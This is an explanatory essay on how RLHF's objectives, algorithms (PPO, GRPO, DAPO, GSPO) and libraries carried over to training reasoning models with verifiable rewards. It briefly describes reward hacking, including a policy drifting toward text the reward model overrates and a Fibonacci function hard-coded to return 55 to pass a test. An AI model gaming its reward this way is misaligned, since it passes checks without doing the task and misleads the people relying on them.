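# From Human-Feedback Training to Reasoning Models: How Much Was Reused, and Did It Matter?

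## What was built for human feedback, and what would count as dependence

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, the result is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models have used the method in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its scores from a model of what people prefer, and it helped turn raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. From 2024, developers also used scores from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. This second kind of training produced reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before giving a final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples.

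Human-feedback training and the later training of reasoning models both draw on older research that taught programs to play games and control robots. That shared origin could explain why the two look alike and often ran on the same algorithms, so these similarities don't show that the second grew out of the first.

### How a language model becomes a policy

A base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, pointed out that a language model already fits that description. Hold the prompt $x$ fixed, let the model generate the continuation $y$, and the probability of each continuation is

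$$\rho(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(xy)}{\rho(x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the probability the model gives to a whole string. The actions are tokens, and a complete response sampled during training is a rollout. The score usually arrives only once, after the last token.

Ziegler and colleagues used a learned reward because nobody knew how to program a score for their tasks. They noted that they could have optimised a reward function directly if the tasks had come with one. As a control, they did this with an automatic sentiment classifier as the known reward. They then hid the classifier's scores and let the system learn only from simulated comparisons between texts. With 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons, it did nearly as well as with direct training.

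### The InstructGPT recipe

Learning the score from people had worked two years earlier on Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a network to predict the answers. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained the policy to score well on that network. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, using 5,000 comparisons for writing style and 60,000 for summaries. Their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labelers more closely, collected 64,832 comparisons, and got summaries that people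 preferred to those written by the original posters.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. The method has three steps.

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.
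2. **A reward model.** For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers took a model from the first step, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it so that the preferred response in each pair got the higher number.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy. PPO dates from 2017 and limits how far each update can move the policy.

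The loss in the second step gives the scores a definite meaning. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of one point therefore means that the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first response. This is a noisy target: InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

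Two other parts of the third step recur in the later history. The first is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, here the one from step one. Without it, the policy can drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The second is the value model, a second network that predicts the expected reward from a partial response. Subtracting that prediction from the reward gives the advantage, which is roughly how much better a rollout did than expected. PPO uses the advantage to decide whether to make the rollout more or less likely. Ouyang and colleagues started the value model from the reward model's weights.

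The recipe worked well enough that labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers can repeat steps two and three, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of outputs from models that had been through only the first step.

Research on human feedback produced reward models, the means of making them, and optimiser code that worked on text, all of which others could use to train language models by reinforcement learning. The means of making reward models included screening tests for labelers, written instructions, ranking interfaces and datasets of comparisons. For the optimiser, Ziegler and colleagues started from an existing implementation of PPO and published their own code, and later work added many small fixes. For instance, Stiennon and colleagues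 gave the value model its own network because updates to a shared one could damage the pretrained policy early in training.

The last item was the pipeline. Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the policy has to generate its own training data. The system therefore alternates between generating text, which is slow because it happens token by token, and updating weights, which uses memory differently. In the InstructGPT recipe, it must also hold a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model. Running all this on hundreds of processors is difficult, and the engineering problem is much the same whatever produces the score.

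### Rewards that a program can check

The name for the newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe. The paper defines RLVR as RLHF with the same objective, but with the reward model replaced by a verifier, a function that checks the answer. In Tülu 3, a correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none. Verifiers can be simple. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests as examples.

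Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on RLHF, gives two small examples. The mathematics example, in *Lecture 5*, asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A reasoning model lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, keeps a running total, and then puts 77 in a box. The verifier extracts the boxed number, compares it with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1. If the model had counted 1 as a prime and boxed 78, the reward would have been 0. The working gets no reward of its own, but the reward applies to the whole rollout, so whatever chain of thought came before a right answer also becomes more likely.

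The coding task asks for a function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the function and gives a reward of 1 if fib(10) equals 55. A function that is off by one place returns 34 or 89 and fails. A function that ignores its input and always returns 55 passes, so reward hacking is possible even without a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used a comprehensive set of hidden test cases for its competition programming problems.

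By contrast, a prompt like "Explain opportunity cost", another of Lambert's examples, has no stored answer, so a score has to reflect someone's view of what is clear and complete. A reward model is useful for prompts like this. Lambert adds that the clean split between the two methods is a simplification for teaching, and that developers now commonly mix the two kinds of reward in one training run.

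### Three tests of dependence, and a rival explanation

Reinforcement learning is now a major part of training language models. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The origins of this training also matter for safety. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term worries about misaligned AI. If reasoning models depended on RLHF, work done partly for safety also sped up the capabilities it was meant to make safe.

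"Depended on" can mean at least three things, though, and they come apart.

*Descent* means that developers copied or adapted a component of the later system from the earlier one. *Functional dependence* means that the later system works worse, or not at all, without the inherited component. *Counterfactual dependence* means that the later system would have come later, or not at all, if nobody had built the earlier one. *Common ancestry*, by contrast, means that two systems are alike because both drew on the same older source, so resemblance alone is weak evidence that one descended from or depended on the other.

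The value model shows how a part can pass one test and fail another. Tülu 3 inherited it directly, starting it from the weights of a reward model trained on general preference data, and credited the practice to the InstructGPT line of work. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this gave a slightly higher score than starting the value model from the same checkpoint as the policy, though both versions improved on the model they began with.

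DeepSeek removed the value model, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons. A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so holding and training it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train a value model to predict the score accurately from every earlier point when only the last token gets a score. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of copies of the language model kept in memory from three to two.

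*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO, which uses a value model, with GRPO, which does not, on a set of competition problems called MATH, using a model of 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but nearly caught up when the researchers changed one parameter so that the algorithm relied least on the value model's predictions. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one fairly small model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence. Still, DeepSeek then trained R1 itself without a value model. Other teams have kept it, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication from February 2025 that used plain PPO. The value model is therefore optional and fails the test of functional dependence, even though Tülu 3's copy passes the test of descent.

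GRPO removed the value network but still compares each rollout with an expected reward, which it estimates with less compute. So a claim that some component was or wasn't needed means little unless we know what replaced it.

Value models can also come from a common ancestor outside human-feedback research. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari players with advantage actor-critic, an algorithm that other researchers had published in 2016 for ordinary game rewards, and its "critic" is a value model. A team that had never read a paper on human feedback could therefore have used one. Tülu 3's value model shows a more specific connection because its weights had already been trained on preference data. Scholars who trace copied manuscripts rely on the same principle. Two scribes may both write correct Latin, but if they share an odd mistake, one probably copied the other or both copied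 the same page.

Different kinds of evidence therefore answer different questions.

| Evidence | What it can bear on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether two methods share a form, and which terms differ | Whether the likeness comes from descent or common ancestry |
| Software histories | Descent, sometimes down to the line of code | Whether the copied code was hard to replace |
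| Laboratories' own records | Descent, and the reasons developers gave for a choice | Whatever the laboratory did not publish |
| Controlled experiments | Functional dependence | Where a part came from |
| Earlier history | Common ancestry, and whether other routes existed | Whether a given team took one of them |
| Counterfactual argument | Counterfactual dependence | The size of any delay, except roughly |

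The counterfactual test is the hardest because the other two tests don't settle it. Developers might have copied a component and relied on it every day, yet been able to write a replacement in a month. RLHF's success could also have hastened reasoning models by drawing money and researchers into reinforcement learning for language models, even if no code was reused. Nobody can rerun the years from 2017 to 2024 without human feedback, so the evidence has to be indirect, and much of it concerns what else was limiting progress. Lambert's lecture, for example, cites several sources for the view that this kind of training only became viable with base models from about 2024 onwards. If that is right, when the software was ready may have mattered less than it seems.

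## Comparing the mathematics: one objective, two sources of reward

Replacing a reward model with a verifier changes one term in the formula that training maximises. The update rule and most of the techniques that keep it stable carry over unchanged, but some of these techniques behave differently with a verifier. Researchers later added several techniques to handle long chains of thought or rewards that can only be 0 or 1.

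### The two objectives

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen reference model. RLHF looks for the weights that maximise

$$J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over prompts $x$ from the dataset and responses $y$ sampled from the policy. The reward model's score is $r_\phi$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drifting from the reference model. The KL term is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses.

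The developers fit the reward model's own weights, $\phi$, beforehand with the pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$. Ouyang and colleagues averaged it over all the pairs from one ranking. Only differences between scores for the same prompt appear in this loss, so adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The level of a score therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

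To get the RLVR objective, replace $r_\phi$ with a verifier $v$:

$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The pairwise loss drops out because there is no reward model to fit. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave a correct answer 10 points instead of 1, which changes only the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. A reward of 10 with $\beta = 0.05$ gives the same trade-off as a reward of 1 with $\beta = 0.005$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward is the probability that the policy answers correctly, so its level is meaningful.

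Both objectives also have the same ideal solution. For a fixed prompt, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $R$ is whichever reward is in use. A verifier therefore multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before everything is rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the reference model is right 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of a right answer rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, which is an accuracy of 65%. A clear solution and a rambling one gain in the same proportion, provided both are correct. With a reward model, the factor can differ between them.

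### Why the source of the score drops out

Nobody can compute the average over all possible responses, so training estimates its gradient from samples. Leave the penalty aside for a moment. For one prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The right-hand side is again an average over responses from the policy. The training code can therefore sample some responses, work out which change in the weights would make each one more likely, multiply that change by the reward, and take the mean. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one reward at the end reaches every token.

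In this formula, $R$ is just a number. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the reward would change if the text changed slightly, so the number can come from a neural network with six billion weights or from a comparison of two strings. If RLHF had worked by passing gradients back through the reward model, a verifier could not have replaced that model.

The estimate is noisy, and developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the response. This leaves the average gradient alone, because

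$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The difference $R-b$ is the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the algorithms in this family differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update.

### PPO

Sampling is expensive, so it would help to make several updates from each batch of rollouts. After the first update, however, the rollouts come from an outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, handled this with the probability ratio

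$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(w_tA_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.50 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the token stops contributing a gradient once updates raise its probability above 0.60. If its advantage is negative, it stops once its probability falls below 0.40. The minimum preserves the gradient when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. For example, a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.30 still gets its full gradient, so later updates can raise it again.

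The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. On seven robot tasks, the formula scored −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

Clipping and the KL penalty both hold the policy back, but they compare it with different models. Clipping uses the policy that produced the current batch, so it limits how much the policy changes with each batch. The penalty in RLHF uses a model that never changes, so it limits how far the policy drifts over the whole of training.

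For its baseline, PPO uses the value model's prediction $V$ at each token. Schulman had worked out how to turn those predictions into advantages two years earlier, again for simulated robots, in a paper with other colleagues (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*). Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the tokens written before position $t$, and $r_t$ any reward that arrives there. Leaving out discounting, as language-model training usually does,

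$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each $\delta$ measures how much the expected reward changed at one token. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later $\delta$s get. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total later reward minus $V(s_t)$. The value model is then only a baseline, and its errors add noise but don't bias the average update. At $\lambda = 0$ the update is much less noisy, but errors in $V$ bias it.

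Long responses make this choice harder. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the term containing the final reward has a weight of about 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, and about $5\times10^{-23}$ for a token 1,000 places before the end. Training then adjusts the early steps of a long chain of thought almost entirely according to changes in the value model's predictions. Those predictions are hard to get right, because a half-finished solution may contain an error that the policy will catch later. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoids the problem but brings back the noise, which grows with the length of the response. PPO nearly caught up with GRPO on the MATH problems when DeepSeek's researchers changed $\lambda$.

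### From leave-one-out to group averages

Researchers working on human feedback also had doubts about the value model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that PPO guards against large, destabilizing updates, which are rare in RLHF because a pretrained policy already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In the paper's experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and $\lambda = 1$ worked best.

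They went back to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from 1992, and treated the whole response as a single action. For a baseline, they used an estimator from 2019 called REINFORCE leave-one-out. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each one's baseline is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

A response has no influence on its own baseline, so the gradient stays unbiased.

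*DeepSeekMath* appeared in the same month, February 2024, with a very similar answer. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage would be the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, because GRPO includes each response in its own baseline. In its own run, DeepSeekMath updated the policy once per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. That run was close to REINFORCE with a group baseline, rescaled rewards and a KL penalty.

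*DeepSeekMath* justified comparing responses within a group by noting that reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question. The algebra supports this, because the pairwise loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. GRPO later became popular for verifier rewards, but part of its original rationale was specific to learned ones. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* takes a reward model as an input, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model.

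### Four rollouts, scored twice

Suppose a policy generates four rollouts for the earlier question about the sum of the primes below 20. Two give the correct answer, 77, and two give 78. The table shows each rollout's verifier reward, an invented but plausible reward-model score, and the GRPO advantage computed from each.

| Rollout | Answer | Verifier reward | Advantage | Reward-model score | Advantage |
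|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 1 | +1 | 2.1 | +1.12 |
| 2 | 78 | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 78 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 77 | 1 | +1 | 1.9 | +0.87 |

The verifier's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model's scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.81. A leave-one-out baseline would give advantages of ±0.67 for the verifier, and +1.20, −1.20, −0.93 and +0.93 for the reward model.

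From this point on, the program is the same. It multiplies each token's log-probability by its rollout's advantage, applies the ratio and the clipping, and adjusts the weights. Only the function that filled in the reward column differs. The verifier's scale doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, since rewards of 0 and 10, or of −1 and 1, also give +1 and −1.

The reward model does add some information. Its scores for rollouts 1 and 4 differ by 0.2, which corresponds to a predicted 55% probability that a labeler would prefer rollout 1, perhaps because its working is easier to follow.

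If all four rollouts are correct, the verifier gives each a reward of 1. Every reward equals the mean, so the gradient from this prompt is zero. A reward model might instead return 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2. These scores are close together, but dividing by their small standard deviation produces advantages of +0.45, −1.34, −0.45 and +1.34. The second rollout gets a stronger downward push than the wrong answers did in the table, although its score is only 0.3 below the best.

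Whether that is useful depends on what the small differences measure. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models had trouble learning from most examples in their preference data, and that their strong predictions, including the incorrect ones, tended to follow response length. When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO with a learned reward can therefore turn a slight bias toward longer text into a full-sized update.

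### What rewards of 0 and 1 do to the algorithm

Groups with no gradient become common as the policy improves. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time gets all 16 right in 19% of groups, and one that succeeds 99% of the time does so in 85%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this through *dynamic sampling*. The system keeps drawing prompts and discards every group that is all correct or all wrong, until it has a full batch of mixed groups.

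*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that discarding groups biases the advantages in the remaining ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. For example, if the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and each group has four rollouts, the remaining groups contain 29% correct answers on average, so a correct answer looks less unusual than it is.

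Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. A single correct answer in a group of eight therefore gets an advantage of +2.65, while each correct answer in a group split four and four gets +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes a variant without the division, named Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

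*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, puts the complaint more strongly, saying that the formula "shouts loudest" about prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails. The lone rollout does get the largest advantage, but the absolute values of all eight advantages sum to only 5.3 in its group, compared with 8 in the even group. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4, so the division narrows the relative gap between the groups without reversing it. This may be useful because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, a problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts can be just the kind it should learn from.

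For large groups, the division turns the gradient of the success rate, $\nabla p$, into exactly $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. If we ignore clipping, GRPO is therefore leave-one-out applied to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) recounts. This result requires the reward to be 0 or 1. A reward model's scores can have any spread at any average, so no such formula holds for them in general.

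### The KL penalty changes its job

In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. A verifier doesn't have this limit, because 77 is the right answer however odd the writing around it. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a policy learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a more recent open model, does the same. Setting $\beta$ to zero also frees the memory that the reference model used.

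The penalty can still be useful with a verifier. When Lambert and colleagues weakened it while training on grade-school mathematics, the policy drifted further, and its average score across a broad set of benchmarks usually fell. A program that checks math answers can't detect that a model has become worse at following instructions, so here the penalty protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. This is a stronger reason to keep it when training a general assistant than when training a specialist in mathematics.

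Developers also put the penalty in different places. InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward token by token, so that

$$r_t = \text{score}_t - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

with a score of zero everywhere except at the last token. The value model must then predict the score and the penalties still to come. GRPO takes the penalty out of the reward and adds it to the loss, using the estimate $u - \log u - 1$ for each token, where $u$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This is never negative, whereas the simple logarithm can be. If the policy makes a token half as likely as the reference does, the logarithm is −0.69 and the estimate is +0.31.

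*DeepSeekMath* moved the penalty out of the reward to avoid complicating the advantage. This also helps when the reward comes from a verifier. If the penalty stayed in the reward, four correct rollouts would no longer have equal rewards, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would turn small differences in penalty into full-sized advantages. The penalty's position depends on the algorithm, though, and doesn't separate RLHF from RLVR. *Tülu 3* used PPO with verifier rewards, while *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward.

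### Changes for longer responses

As published, GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses:

$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{S_1}{|y_1|}+\dots+\frac{S_G}{|y_G|}\right),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $S_i$ is the sum of those tokens' terms. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a push of −0.01 on each token if it has 100 tokens, and only −0.0001 if it has 10,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) spells out the result: the formula favours brevity in correct answers and length in incorrect ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* suggests that this could be part of the reason why responses kept getting longer as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a precursor of R1. If so, some of the growth that looked like deeper thinking was an artefact of the averaging.

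Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. The bias from dividing by each response's length would also arise with a reward model, but it matters more when one response can be a hundred times longer than another. DAPO's system allowed up to 20,480 tokens per response. At that scale, the limit also becomes a problem, because a sound argument that is cut off before it finishes is scored as a failure. *DAPO* replaces this abrupt penalty with one that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

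Another group of changes concerns the ratio $w_t$. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, clipping lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise to only about 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, and DAPO reports that the policy's responses soon became nearly identical. It introduces *asymmetric clipping*, which raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. Over ten batches, that could multiply the probability of a rare token by about 12, compared with 6 under the old limit. The problem also occurs outside reasoning, but it is more serious when the policy has to learn behavior it rarely shows at the start.

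Clipping can also silence a token altogether. Suppose that a rare word which begins a useful correction doubles in probability after the first few updates on a batch. PPO and GRPO then ignore it for the rest of that batch. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), which the Chinese company MiniMax used for its M1 model in 2025, puts a ceiling on the weight instead:

$$\operatorname{sg}\!\big[\operatorname{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\;A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

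Here $\operatorname{sg}$ marks the clipped weight as a constant, so every token keeps a gradient and the clip only limits the gradient's size.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response,

$$w_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a thousand has a ratio of 3 and the others stay at 1, the ratio for the response is 1.001. The argument for this is that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. There is a cost, because a response whose ratio crosses the limit can lose the gradient from all its tokens at once. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GSPO clips many more tokens than GRPO, and that the length bias does more harm there.

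CISPO and GSPO both came from developers of large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The token ratios in these models can be erratic, and a longer response is more likely to contain an extreme one. These problems would remain if a reward model supplied the score. Of the changes since 2024, dynamic sampling and the argument over the standard deviation are the most closely connected to verifiers, because both depend on rewards with only two values.

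### One equation, two possible histories

Two teams could arrive at the RLVR objective without the KL penalty from different starting points. One could take PPO from the 2017 paper and apply it to a language model with unit tests as the reward, without knowing about human-feedback training. The other could start from the InstructGPT recipe, replace the reward model with the same tests and set $\beta$ to zero. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, calls updating a model according to whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". That description fits equally well whether RLVR came from human-feedback training or both came from earlier reinforcement learning.

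The KL penalty against a frozen reference model is slightly better evidence of reuse from human-feedback training, because the PPO paper tested a penalty against the policy's own previous version. DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 both used a frozen reference, as InstructGPT had, but later reasoning projects often removed the penalty.

The division by response length looks more like a copying error, since the derivation of the policy gradient gives no reason for it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports it in TRL, a library that many developers used for RLHF, and in the PPO code of two open reasoning projects, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. But programmers also average over tokens in pretraining, where the division does no harm because sequences usually have a fixed length. Two teams could have carried the habit over independently, and only the code's history can show whether one copied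 it from the other.

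## Tracing the software: human-feedback libraries used for reasoning

Several of the first open projects to train reasoning models used software written for human-feedback training, and their papers name the library they started from. DeepSeek, however, did not fully release R1's implementation, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, and *DAPO* makes the same complaint about o1. Open code can therefore show whether the projects that tried to reproduce these models reused human-feedback software, but not whether the original models did.

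### One pass through the training loop

An RLHF library repeats a short loop throughout training. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows the PPO version in eight lines of code. Most of those lines start a much larger program that runs one of the models across many graphics processors (GPUs). The table follows one pass through the loop and marks what changes when a verifier supplies the reward.

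| Step | With a reward model | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Load prompts | Prompts alone are enough | Each prompt needs a stored answer or a set of tests |
| Generate rollouts | The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt | No change |
| Score | A neural network reads each response and returns a number | A program compares the answer with the stored one, or runs the tests |
| Compute reference probabilities | The frozen reference model gives a probability for every token | No change, or no such step if the developers drop the KL penalty |
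| Compute advantages | The program compares the rewards with the value model's predictions | No change, or group averages replace the value model |
| Update | PPO adjusts the policy and the value model | No change, except that there may be no value model |
| Copy weights | The generator receives the new policy | No change |

Only loading and scoring have to change, and the new scoring code can be very short. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints a two-line verifier. The first line imports the Math-Verify library, and the second parses the stored answer and the model's answer and compares them. Much of the work moves into preparing the data, because a simple checker can't handle every kind of answer. Open-Reasoner-Zero left out multiple-choice questions and proofs. DAPO's developers had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer became an integer. If the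 original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the rewritten problem asked for $a+b+c$.

Most of PPO's running time goes to steps that work the same way whether the reward comes from a reward model or a verifier. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) timed each step on 1,024 prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the whole pass took 471 seconds, of which generation took 263, updates 171, copying weights 4, and computing rewards and probabilities 33. That last step took 7% of the time at this size, 21% with a 34-billion-parameter policy, and 5% and 7% at the other two sizes. Replacing the reward model with a verifier removes only part of the work in that step.

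Replacing the reward model frees more memory if developers also remove the value model. OpenRLHF's sample configuration for a 70-billion-parameter policy uses 16 GPUs. Four hold the policy and the reference model, four hold the value model and the reward model, and eight generate text. Replacing the reward model frees some memory on the second group, but the value model still occupies those GPUs. If developers also switch from PPO to GRPO, they no longer need the value model, and all four GPUs are free.

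### Which project started from which library

One line of software begins with OpenAI's 2019 preference-learning code. TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) is a widely used library from Hugging Face. Von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020) write in *TRL* that its PPO code "largely follows the structure" of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, and they link to OpenAI's code. This shows that TRL's design descended from OpenAI's, but not how much of its code did.

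The same file has an example that sets the reward to 1.0, with a comment that the reward could come from human feedback or another model. A verifier's score would fit in the same place, so TRL's optimiser was never tied to a reward model. But TRL's documentation presented the library as a human-feedback pipeline. An older page, Hugging Face's *TRL*, lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO, the three steps of the InstructGPT recipe.

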